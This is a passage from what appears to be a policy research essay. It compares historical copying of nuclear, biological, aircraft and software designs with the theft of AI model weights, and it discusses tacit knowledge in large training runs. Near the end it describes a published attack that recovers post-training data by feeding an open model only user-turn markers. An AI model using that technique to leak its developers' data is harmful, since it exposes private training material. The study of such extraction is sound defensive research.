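Fuchs was not the only source. In 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant spying for Moscow, passed on a secret government report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard account, *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes what happened next in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Moscow did nothing with the report at first, partly because the German army was advancing on the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw intelligence, suspected a trap. When the physicist Igor Kurchatov saw it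 about a year later, he judged that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. He took charge of a small research project, which Stalin made the country's top priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, received Fuchs's material in the second half of 1945. He and his colleagues were already working on their own design, but decided that copying the American one would be safer. Khariton later told Holloway that they were under pressure to build the bomb quickly.

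The documents did not supply mines, reactors, factories or trained workers. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. According to official figures quoted by Holloway, more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in 1951, two years after the first test. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and production plants.

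Even the weapons laboratory, where Fuchs's documents should have helped most, grew as Los Alamos had. When Khariton asked for 70 people, an official asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. His scientists were inexperienced in factory production, so in 1948 a general with a background in mechanical engineering became his deputy and took charge of it. Khariton said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments, because his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and tests.

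Some of that repetition came from distrust and secrecy and had little to do with tacit knowledge. Beria did not fully trust either his spies or his scientists, so the programme had good reason to check everything. An organisation that has to hide a stolen design from its own engineers will also make poor use of it. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so many believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and some admired his intuition when he was often drawing on intelligence reports.

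Khariton was also defending his colleagues' reputation. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* says that in the 1990s former intelligence officers claimed credit for the Soviet bomb, and the angry scientists published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. They admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said it left many questions for them to answer. A book review in the CIA's journal sides with the officers, calling the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet spying on the American project.

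The Soviet Union tested its copy on 29 August 1949, four years and two months after the meeting in Santa Fe. The Americans had built the original in about three years. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, so even with the design he was two years late. Most of the delays Holloway describes were in making the nuclear material. Engineers had to shut down the first production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no uranium usable in a bomb until 1951.

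### How much time did the spies save?

The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's work, gives his view that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" off the Soviet programme. History Today cites a more definite estimate, that Fuchs brought the Soviet bomb forward by six months to two years. If so, the programme would have taken between four and a half and six years without him, instead of four, and the share of the time he saved is:

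Low estimate: 0.5 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 11%

High estimate: 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 33%

Nobody can know how long the programme would have taken without Fuchs, but two facts make the range plausible. First, in September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design, which its scientists had been developing alongside the copy. Without the American design, they could probably have tested their own by then, since they would have put all their effort into it. Second, the bomb could not be ready before the reactors had made its material, and a good design could not speed up the reactors.

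Captured uranium may have saved the Soviet programme as much time as espionage did. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and shipped it home. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

In 1945 many military people and politicians in the West expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build a bomb, according to The New York Review of Books. In 1946 the CIA estimated that it would have one between 1950 and 1953. The Soviet test in 1949 shocked the West, largely because the West had underestimated Soviet scientists. Holloway stresses that the country had built a strong community of physicists in the 1920s and 1930s, who could use the intelligence and could have gone on without it, though more slowly.

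### Britain had some of the people

Britain also set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, but unlike the Soviet Union, it had the advantage that more than twenty members of its wartime team had worked at Los Alamos, in many of the laboratory's divisions. After Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, they could no longer consult the American records, so they compiled a manual from memory, hoping it would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs, who had returned to Britain, was especially useful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work at Los Alamos, and because he had taken papers with him when his colleagues had not.

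The project started in 1947 and tested its first bomb in October 1952. The British veterans could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle clearly, but they knew much less about how to make each part, because none of them had worked on all of it. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon itself.

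The British team wanted to stay close to the American design for what one member called the "safe feeling" of making something known to work. But they were worried about safety and planned to handle the bomb differently in the aircraft, so the project's leader, William Penney, altered the design in September 1950, and the team changed it again the following year. Copyists rarely work in the same circumstances as the original makers, and each change they make to a design brings back some of the uncertainty that copying was supposed to remove.

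MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates allow a rough comparison of the first five countries to test a bomb.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | People from an earlier programme | Tried to copy a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
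| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

Britain had both a design and some of the people, and took as long as France, which apparently had neither. This is only weak evidence against the idea that experienced people make copying quick, because the countries were not equally well supplied or equally determined. Britain had less to spend on producing nuclear material than the superpowers, and other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. All five countries also had to make their own material, so the years in the table reflect industrial strength as much as know-how. For these reasons, MacKenzie and Spinardi refuse to say how long it takes to design a bomb.

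Two other patterns in their evidence are easier to interpret. The first tests in all these countries seem to have succeeded, so missing know-how delayed them but did not stop them. The Soviet Union, Britain and China then took three to five years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, compared with seven for the United States. Once a team had built one weapon, it could evidently develop the next at least as quickly as the originators had.

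### Centrifuges in Pakistan, Iran and Libya

Gas centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, slightly for power stations or highly for weapons. Their spread allows a closer comparison than the early bombs do, because three countries worked from related designs with different kinds of help.

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a European doctorate, joined a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He translated technical documents and visited the Dutch enrichment plant. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers, and the next year he took charge of a new enrichment laboratory. His staff enriched a little uranium in 1978, and by most accounts his plant was producing weapons-grade material by the early or middle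 1980s, some six to eight years after he took over.

Khan had worked among the people who designed Urenco's centrifuges, though he had not designed them himself. Pakistan also had qualified engineers, and many of Urenco's suppliers were willing to sell to it. India's nuclear test in 1974 had given Pakistan's government an urgent motive to build a bomb.

From the 1980s, Khan and his associates sold the same technology abroad. Iran bought drawings and sample parts in 1987 and parts for several hundred centrifuges in the mid-1990s, some of them discarded by Pakistan. Iran announced its first enriched uranium from a working chain of centrifuges in April 2006, 19 years after the first purchase. It later installed about 19,000 centrifuges, most of them still of the old design, and developed better ones.

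Missing know-how accounts for only part of those 19 years. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988, worked in secret until dissidents exposed its main plant in 2002, and suspended enrichment for much of 2003 to 2006 while it negotiated with European governments. The best documented delay from missing know-how was much shorter. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) recounts that many Iranian centrifuges destroyed themselves, and the engineers did not know why until they found that assembly workers had been leaving out a simple precaution. Carrigan thinks the mistake destroyed a number of machines and probably wasted weeks of work. Anyone from a working plant could have told them the answer at once. A programme that has to discover many such things by itself could lose years, but it can learn each of them without an insider.

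Libya made a deal with Khan's network in 1997 and received complete centrifuges, parts and later a weapon design. When it renounced the programme in December 2003, it had no working enrichment plant, and inspectors found much of the equipment still packed. Libya told them it had nobody competent to evaluate the weapon design. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Unclear Physics* (2016), traced the failure to the weakness of the Libyan state, whose ruler had undermined the institutions that could have planned and managed the project.

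All three countries had drawings, so the drawings do not explain why their results differed. Pakistan had a returning insider, its own engineers and a government in a hurry. Iran had no such insider but had enough engineers to work things out slowly. Libya tried to buy everything but had too few people able to use what it bought.

Carrigan's wider survey fits this pattern. Countries that succeeded almost always relied on their own scientists and sent many of the first generation abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear laboratories. They almost never gave foreigners a significant part of the work. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Khan similarly learned in the Netherlands, though neither his employer nor the Dutch government had agreed to how he used what he learned.

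American officials said that Pakistan also received from China the complete design of a bomb that China had already tested, but that Pakistani engineers still took several years to master it. One official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." The officials had reason to play up Chinese involvement, and neither China nor Pakistan has confirmed their claims.

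### Was tacit knowledge really the obstacle?

R. Scott Kemp, a physicist and former State Department adviser, disputes the idea that foreign know-how was the key to building centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he reviewed the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries and found that small teams with modest budgets and ordinary engineering skills had often built working machines from scratch. If so, a programme could recreate the know-how fairly cheaply without stolen drawings or an experienced insider. Kemp concluded that export restrictions cannot keep a determined country from enriching uranium and that governments should pay more attention to why countries want the bomb.

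His evidence counts heavily against the strong form of the tacit-knowledge argument, in which know-how passes only from person to person, but less against a weaker form. Building a successful prototype is much easier than running a plant with thousands of machines reliably for years. Most of the teams in his survey also worked in countries with good engineers, so they already had plenty of tacit knowledge about metalwork, measurement and fast-turning machinery. They lacked experience with this particular machine, but they could gain that by trying to build it. Libya's failure suggests that general engineering experience is harder to do without.

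Pakistan's and Iran's programmes may look slow next to Kemp's small teams because the two countries used designs that others had developed. An engineer who designs his own simple machine knows why he made each choice, but one who builds a more advanced machine from someone else's drawings may not know the reasons for its design, so he can't easily tell which details he could safely change. Copying a better design can therefore take longer than designing a simpler one.

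Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued in a 2007 paper that tacit knowledge arises between people as they negotiate what needs explaining and what they can take for granted. He objected to treating it as a fixed stock that people carry until they pass it on or die. A machinist and a designer who have worked together for years leave much unsaid. When a stranger joins them, they have to explain more, and they find they can easily write down some of what had seemed impossible to record. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of bomb-making is tacit, since the answer depends on who is talking to whom.

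Sims's point applies to the Soviet case. Fuchs was a theoretician, and his description left out much of what the people who made and assembled the parts would have known. Khariton's staff had to find it out themselves, but that does not prove that nobody could have told them. If Fuchs had also been able to copy the production records and question the machinists, the gap might have been much smaller. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge a version of this problem. They call their conclusion tentative because the historians they relied on were not trying to separate tacit from written knowledge in neighbouring fields such as metallurgy.

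The nearest thing to a test with complete documents is the Livermore laboratory, which opened in 1952. Its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written, but few had designed a weapon before, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos, and its first two tests, in 1953, failed. *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article by Michael Dennis in the CIA's journal, calls this an excellent example of how hard it is to build a weapon without tacit knowledge. The failures show that reading another team's papers does not make people good at original design, but they are weak evidence about whether Livermore's staff could have copied a Los Alamos design.

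Dennis's overall judgement is more cautious than his example. He thinks a country without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but is unlikely to have to give up. He calls the lack of it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and cites North Korea as a country that was hard to stop once it had made the bomb a priority. He gives no figure for the delay, but considers it valuable because diplomats and intelligence agencies could use the time. He wrote as a private citizen without access to classified material, and his article mostly interprets other people's histories, including MacKenzie and Spinardi's, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

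### How many years of delay?

The cases suggest, as only a rough estimate, that a country with good engineers, money and strong political backing still needed about four to eight years of work after getting the design. The Soviet Union tested its copy four years after receiving the design, and Britain tested its bomb five years after starting its project. Pakistan took six to eight years to turn Urenco's designs into a plant producing material for weapons. According to the American account, it took several more years to master the Chinese bomb design, though part of that work probably overlapped with the work on the plant.

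Only some of that time came from not having the designers. The original American project had needed three years, so a country copying it would have spent most of its time building mines, reactors and plants even if every designer had come along. The Soviet Union's two-year slip from 1947 to 1949 is one measure of the extra delay, although it also reflects Kurchatov's optimism and the state of a country that had just lost some 27 million people in the war. If three years is what a project needs with the best people and unlimited money, the Soviet project took one year longer than that and the British project two. This comparison is crude, because Britain was poorer and the Americans were inventing while the others were copying.

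These figures are consistent with missing know-how causing a delay of one to three years, and five years is hard to rule out for a less capable copyist, such as Pakistan in the 1970s. Iran's 19 years are an upper limit for a country with engineers but little outside help, and most of those years have political explanations. Libya's delay can't be measured, because its programme had made no real progress after six years. The length of the delay depends much more on who is copying than on how good the stolen documents are.

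## When have other stolen designs paid off, and how far do they resemble AI models?

The nuclear programmes spent most of their time building mines, reactors and plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from not having the original designers. Other copyists had much less to build, or had better help. Some struggled for years despite having the documents, while others had a working product almost at once.

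### Germ weapons and jet engines

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a germ-weapons plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, to mass-produce a weapon that an older military plant at Sverdlovsk had already made. Stepnogorsk had no need to steal anything, since it received documents and some experienced staff from Sverdlovsk. It still needed years to make the same weapon.

The plant is one of the main cases studied by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University. Her 2012 journal article *Barriers to Bioweapons* argued that success in this field depends on intangible factors such as management, the organisation of the work and the social environment. She found the same obstacles in South Africa's programme and in that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that secrecy makes them worse, because people who have to hide their work share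 less of what they know. Her 2015 book concluded that such programmes rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend.

Stepnogorsk is strong evidence that documents and a few experienced people may not be enough, since both plants belonged to one state that wanted the transfer to work. But some of the delay was specific to working with living organisms, which vary and respond to their surroundings, so a procedure that works at one site may fail at another. The staff also had to get a new plant running, which takes time in any industry.

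Military aircraft are a better-known example. A Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court in 2016 to conspiring with hackers who stole data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters, among other aircraft. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) asked why thefts like this had not allowed China to match American fighters. It noted that before the First World War, Germany was able to build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* and so challenge the strongest navy in the world. It argued that military technology had since become so much more complex that imitation no longer saved time or money.

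Their main example is the jet engine. In an article for The Washington Post, they wrote that China had not managed to produce engines reliable and powerful enough for its newest fighters because it had not mastered the materials and manufacturing processes. A drawing can specify how accurate a part must be, but the factory still has to achieve that accuracy thousands of times. They made an important exception for countries that have already reached the last stage of development, which might gain a great deal from one stolen detail about how to make a material. Engineers on the American F-117 estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost.

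China has since made progress, and by 2021 it was showing its J-20 fighter with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. It probably got there through years of its own engineering as well as theft, so this suggests that complexity delayed China but did not stop it. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) also points out that China is much better placed to use foreign technology than the Soviet Union was, because its firms are part of global supply chains and its students and universities take part in international research.

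### A bomber copied in two years

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers, the most advanced of the time, made emergency landings near Vladivostok, and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. The Soviet Union stopped work on Tupolev's own long-range bomber to concentrate on the copy, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

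Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how Tupolev copied the B-29. Engineers took one aircraft apart and measured, weighed and photographed each of its thousands of pieces. They kept a second as a reference and used the third to gather data and train crews. Draftsmen worked around the clock, and Tupolev used the work of scores of design bureaus, dozens of research institutes and hundreds of factories. The first copy, the Tu-4, left the assembly line on 28 February 1947, 20 months after the order, and flew on 19 May. By 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270.

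Boeing had also taken about two years, from the order for its prototypes in August 1940 to the first flight in September 1942, so the copy went from order to first flight hardly any faster than the original. The comparison is a little unfair to Tupolev, because Boeing's first B-29 was a prototype, whereas the first Tu-4 came from a factory equipped to make many more.

Stalin insisted on an exact copy, since a change to one part would force changes to others. Tupolev enforced this on suppliers who wanted to use their own parts, partly because he feared that Beria, the intelligence chief, might treat any change as treason. Even so, Tupolev could not copy everything exactly, because Soviet mills worked in metric sizes and could not switch to American ones. A sheet one-sixteenth of an inch thick, for example, measures 1.5875 millimetres. For each part, engineers had to choose between a slightly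 thicker sheet, which was heavier, and a slightly thinner one, which was weaker. The finished aircraft was within 1% of its target weight.

Tupolev used a Soviet engine, so he did not have to copy the component that later gave China so much trouble. Soviet factories had built engines under licence from Wright, the American company that made the B-29's engines, and had a suitable one of their own. He also had a design bureau with long experience of large aircraft, and Soviet intelligence had already collected manuals and photographs of the B-29, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. The Tu-4 shows how fast a capable industry can copy a product when it has several examples, government support and its own version of the hardest part. A country without an aircraft industry could not have built the Tu-4 from the same four bombers.

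### Sinovel and the turbine software

Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, used to buy electronics and software from the American company AMSC to control the flow of power from its turbines to the grid. According to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, by March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had contracted to buy over $700 million more.

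Instead of paying, Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who headed the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. On 7 March 2011, Karabasevic secretly downloaded the source code, the human-readable form of the software, from a computer in Wisconsin. Sinovel then installed software compiled from that code in several turbines in Massachusetts. A jury convicted the company in 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*. AMSC lost over $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce.

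*Sinovel Fined for AMSC Trade Secret Theft* (DelGatto, 2018) reports a fine of $1.5 million and a settlement with AMSC of $57.5 million. Sinovel also had to pay $850,000 to other victims.

(1.5 + 57.5 + 0.85) ÷ 800 ≈ 7.5%

The penalty was a small fraction of the $800 million Sinovel had owed or promised to pay, although most of that was for goods it had not yet received.

Sinovel had to build little to use the stolen code, because it already made turbines, knew the product as a customer, and had hired an engineer who understood the code. The court record doesn't show how much he changed it. Sinovel was China's largest turbine maker in 2010, but it then lost most of its business, and the Shanghai stock exchange delisted it in 2020. An accounting scandal and a slump in orders contributed a lot to this decline, so it is weak evidence about the value of the stolen code.

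### How much East Germany gained from its spies

We can't tell from individual cases how often theft benefits the thief, because the best-known cases tend to be spectacular. The only large measurement comes from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, had informants in Western companies and logged what they delivered in a database that happened to survive the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry from 1970 to 1989.

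A working paper by Glitz and Meyersson (2017) explains the data and method at length. The database listed 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, of whom half delivered four items or fewer. Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords such as "optics" or "IBM". The two economists matched the most common keywords to 16 industries and counted how many items each industry had received. They then compared these counts with total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the quantity of machines and workers does not explain. In their formula

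Y = A × K^0.33 × L^0.67

*Y* is an industry's output, *K* its capital, *L* its number of workers and *A* its productivity. If two industries have the same machines and workforce but one produces twice as much, its *A* is twice as high.

For every industry they calculated the gap between West and East German productivity, as a logarithm, and tested whether the gap shrank more after a larger inflow of stolen information. In simplified form, their main estimate was

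change in gap over three years = −0.049 × (items received in the previous three years per million euros of output) + other influences

The other influences included the initial gap and the number of patent applications on each side. The number of items of information per million euros had a standard deviation of 1.4. An industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros than usual would therefore close the gap by 0.049 × 1.4 ≈ 0.069, or about 7 points, over the next three years.

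The Stasi chose its targets, so if it had concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, spying would look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the calculation using only the part of the inflow of information that they could predict from informants who were already active in 1970, before later changes in the Stasi's priorities. In another test they used the sudden drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger estimates of the effect than the main one. They also looked at the gap between West Germany and 18 other countries that had received none of the information, and Stasi spying did not seem to reduce it.

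In the published version, they estimated that without espionage the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper put West German productivity in 1989 at 189% above East Germany's, which makes the ratio 1 ÷ 2.89, or about 35%. On that basis:

35% × (1 − 0.133) ≈ 30%

The spies were therefore worth roughly five points to an economy that was still about 65 points behind. The estimate is uncertain. The working paper put the loss at only about 6%, although the estimated effect of a given amount of information hardly changed between the two versions. But spying was cheap. According to its last head, the foreign intelligence service had a yearly operating budget of 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks at the end of the 1980s, while the working paper estimated the benefit in 1988 at about €4.6 billion.

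Most of the information seems to have been of little use. Stasi staff gave the top mark to only 2.8% of the items they graded for quality, but those items had by far the largest effect. Items with middling grades had no measurable effect. But items with low grades also seemed to help, which suggests that either the grades or the estimates are unreliable.

The spying also helped most where East Germany was already close behind. Glitz and Meyersson split the observations into four groups by the size of the gap. The effect of one more item per million euros of output was −0.388 in the group with the smallest gap, −0.128 and −0.065 in the middle two, and −0.032 in the group with the largest, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They think engineers in industries close to the frontier could use the information more easily. This is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's idea of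 absorptive capacity and with the Gillis' remark about the final stages of a project.

### Catching up without innovating

The historian Kristie Macrakis, who spent years in the same archives, judged the spying more harshly. Her book *Seduced by Secrets* concludes that the Stasi's scientific spying was mostly futile as a way of overtaking the West, and that East Germany should have invested in innovation instead. Harvard Magazine's *The Seductions of Snooping* quotes her: "A scientific establishment based on pirated and cloned technology can never be a leader."

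Computing was Macrakis's clearest example. East German engineers reverse engineered the IBM 360, the leading mainframe computer of the 1960s, and by 1973 a factory in Dresden was making 80 to 100 computers a year. Memory chips were much harder. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip. Informants delivered several packages over the next two years, and in September 1988 the company presented its first chips to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, when Japanese firms were already mass-producing such chips. Macrakis told the journal *Science*, in remarks reproduced by OODA Loop, that the computing effort ended as "a fiasco" because easy access to secrets had discouraged East Germany from investing in its own research.

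Glitz and Meyersson's figures partly support her. About two-thirds of the items they could assign to an industry concerned computers and electronics, yet West Germany's productivity lead over East Germany in that industry grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. The working paper estimates that the lead would have reached 562% without the spying, so theft slowed East Germany's relative decline in this fast-changing industry but did not stop it.

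They also found that industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. For an industry with an inflow one standard deviation higher, the estimate is

0.115 × 1.4 ≈ 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output

which is about half the East German average of 0.31. This fits Macrakis's claim that spying displaced research, but there is another possible explanation. A company can't easily patent an idea it has stolen, so patents could fall even if its laboratories were as busy as before.

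The disagreement is largely about what counts as success. Glitz and Meyersson found that spying narrowed the gap, while Macrakis found that it did not make East Germany a leader in science and technology. Meyersson told *Science* that spying is a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader". East Germany also had handicaps that a modern thief might not have. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, BSE's summary of the working paper, lists the country's planned economy and the Western trade embargo among the reasons to be cautious about applying the result today.

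### Blueprint, product and factory

Most of these copyists had information about a product and still had to make it, whereas stolen weights are the finished product. A Tu-4 could only approximate a B-29, but a copied file is identical to the original. The thief can confirm this with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. Each extra Tu-4 took aluminium, engines and thousands of hours of work, but a second copy of the weights takes only some storage.

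| Case | What the copyist had | What it still had to make |
|---|---|---|
| Stepnogorsk | Documents and some experienced staff | The product, in a new plant |
| Chinese jet engines | Stolen data, foreign engines to study | Materials, processes and the engines |
| Tu-4 | Four aircraft, manuals, a similar engine | Nearly every part, and the production lines |
| Sinovel | Source code, an engineer who knew it, its own turbines | Little beyond fitting the software |
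| Thief running a stolen model | The finished model | A working set-up of chips and software |
| Thief building a successor | The finished model | Data, practice tasks, graders, training code and a new model |

The delays at Stepnogorsk and in China's engine factories are poor guides for a thief who only wants to run the model, because those programmes lost time on work where a person can follow the instructions and still get a bad product. Sinovel is a much closer match, since it took software and used it on machines it already had. Its case may still make running a stolen model look too easy, because Sinovel had been AMSC's customer and its turbines suited the software. A thief's chips may be very different from those the model's developer used, and much can go wrong in the software around the weights, as hosts of open-weight models have found. Such faults cause delays of days or weeks,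 though, not the years that Stepnogorsk needed.

Sinovel also put the stolen software in turbines that other companies ran, and the American builders of the Massachusetts turbines helped investigators make their case. A thief who sold access to a stolen model would take a similar risk of exposure, but one who used it only in its own data centres would not.

The software comparison is misleading for a thief who wants to alter the model. Sinovel wanted the source code because engineers can read and change it, while a compiled program is very hard to modify. Nobody can read weights either, but a developer can still change them through further training, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The Tu-4 is a better comparison here. Its makers fitted different engines and guns, built a passenger version, and later adapted the bomber to refuel other aircraft and launch missiles. They could do this because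 they had the whole aircraft and knew how aircraft work.

A thief who wants to build a successor is roughly in the position of someone who has a working aircraft but no factory. For the Tu-4, Tupolev's engineers reconstructed the production process from the product in under two years. They could do this because an engineer can learn a good deal about how to make a part by examining it. They could measure a wing panel, analyse its metal and send a drawing to a factory. Model weights, by contrast, keep almost no trace of the text and practice tasks that produced them.

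Copying the B-29 also taught Soviet industry a great deal, because factories had to learn how to make each part. *Carbon Copy Bomber* credits the project with modernising the whole aircraft industry, down to its smallest suppliers. Tupolev's bureau applied what it had learned to larger bombers, including the Tu-95, which first flew in 1952 and kept the B-29's fuselage width. A thief who copies a weight file gets an exact copy that is easy to run, but learns nothing comparable, because copying the file takes no skill. To build the next model, the thief's engineers would have to learn by training models themselves, and the stolen one could only give them a better starting point.

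The evidence from slow copyists does apply here. Stepnogorsk needed years even with documents and experienced staff, and a thief with only the weights would have neither. But much of the work at Stepnogorsk and in engine factories was physically making every item to the same standard. A training run can also fail for reasons that are hard to trace, but engineers can copy working code exactly to a second site. A thief who also has the victim's training code and similar chips should face a shorter delay than in those cases.

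East Germany's experience suggests that how much a thief gains also depends on how far behind it is. East German engineers could use stolen information only if they were nearly as good as the people it came from, so the industries furthest behind gained least. The same should be true of thieves who want to build a successor to a stolen model, so a developer a few months behind the leader would gain more than a country with no serious AI programme. But among thieves who only want to run the model, the one furthest behind gains most, because they all get the same model and it had less to begin with.

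For a thief who wants to keep pace, the closest parallel is the East German electronics industry, which received stolen secrets steadily for two decades and still fell further behind. Stealing a single model would provide only one such delivery. The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, was also ageing by the time the Soviet Union had it in large numbers. Boeing flew the B-47, a jet bomber, in December 1947, only four months after the Tu-4 appeared in public, and by 1951 Soviet-built jet fighters over Korea were shooting down enough B-29s that the Americans moved them to night raids. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept pace because its own designers were already working on the next aircraft, whereas East Germany, if Macrakis is right, let stolen technology replace its own research. A state that stole a frontier model could make the same mistake if it moved chips and engineers from its own training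 runs to serving the stolen model.

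## Can a thief get the missing know-how in other ways?

A thief who wants to build a successor to a stolen model needs data, graders, code and experience that the weight file does not contain. The argument's fifth premise is that the thief cannot quickly steal, buy, hire or reinvent them. This is most plausible if most of the know-how is tacit, because a thief can copy a document but not an engineer's judgement.

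### How much of the craft is tacit?

In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, along with its engineers' logbook, an unusually frank record of a large training run. The run took about two months on 992 chips, and the engineers had to restart it by hand at least 35 times after hardware failures. Sometimes the model's error shot up for no obvious reason, and they went back to a saved copy, lowered the learning rate and carried on. They found by trial that only some saved copies were safe to restart from, and worked out which internal readings to check. Their paper explains the method, so anyone can now follow it.

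By 2024 Meta's software handled most of this work. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips. Over 54 days, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, but engineers had to make significant interventions only three times.

OPT: 992 chips × 60 days ÷ 35 ≈ one manual restart per 1,700 chip-days

Llama 3.1: 16,384 chips × 54 days ÷ 3 ≈ one significant intervention per 295,000 chip-days

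The two counts aren't exactly comparable, since "significant intervention" is a stricter description than "manual restart". But the gap is so large that software, which a thief can copy, must have taken over most of the recovery work.

In a recorded conversation in April 2025 about GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, Sam Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with everything the company now knew. Alex Paino, who had led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pre-training, thought it would take five to ten people, whereas GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. His colleague Daniel Selsam added that just knowing something is possible is "a huge cheat code".

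Paino's estimate of five to ten people doesn't apply directly to a thief's staff, because Altman's question let him pick anyone at OpenAI and use all of its current systems. Those people would have had years of experience and a great deal of finished code. The remark is still good evidence that know-how becomes easier to pass on as it ages. Two years after GPT-4, most of what hundreds of people had learned was in the company's software, and a small group could operate it.

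The conversation also contains examples of judgement that is harder to write down. Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, quote the team on how often the run looked bad and then turned out to be fine, which was "probably about half the time". Deciding whether to stop a run that costs millions of dollars is the kind of skill people learn by sitting beside others who do it. The team also chased a crash that happened only once every hundred or thousand steps and would have been easy to ignore. The cause was a faulty addition routine in PyTorch, the public software most developers use. The fix is explicit knowledge that anyone can have, but the team's habit of not tolerating small unexplained faults is closer to what Collins called collective knowledge.

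These were OpenAI employees talking in a promotional video, so they had good reason to make the work sound both difficult and under control, but their account agrees with Meta's records and with Cursor's report on its failed 4-bit runs. Tacit knowledge seems to be concentrated in the newest and largest training runs, where engineers are still finding out what goes wrong. A thief would lack little of the knowledge needed to train a model as good as those of two years ago, but much more of what is needed to match the victim's next model.

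### What the weights give away

Developers may fine-tune a two-terabyte model on less than one gigabyte of examples, so the weights can retain a far larger share of that data than of the pre-training text.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found a simple way to recover some of these examples. The special markers that separate the user's words from the model's appear mostly in post-training. The researchers gave a model only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. It made up a user's question and answered it, and many of these questions closely matched real ones from its post-training.

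They could check this because the makers of OLMo 2, an open model, had published all its training data. The researchers generated a million samples from the 13-billion-weight version and compared each with the 939,000 worked examples in that data. They used a second model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. In one case, OLMo reproduced an arithmetic question, its correct answer and its explanation but changed some of the wrong options. A letter-by-letter comparison would have missed this match, and the researchers estimate that such comparisons undercount what a model has memorized at least tenfold.

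They then tested whether the extracted examples were useful. They post-trained one copy of the base version of a smaller OLMo model, with 7 billion weights, on the original examples and another on about 930,000 extracted ones. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Trained on the original examples | Trained on extracted examples |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
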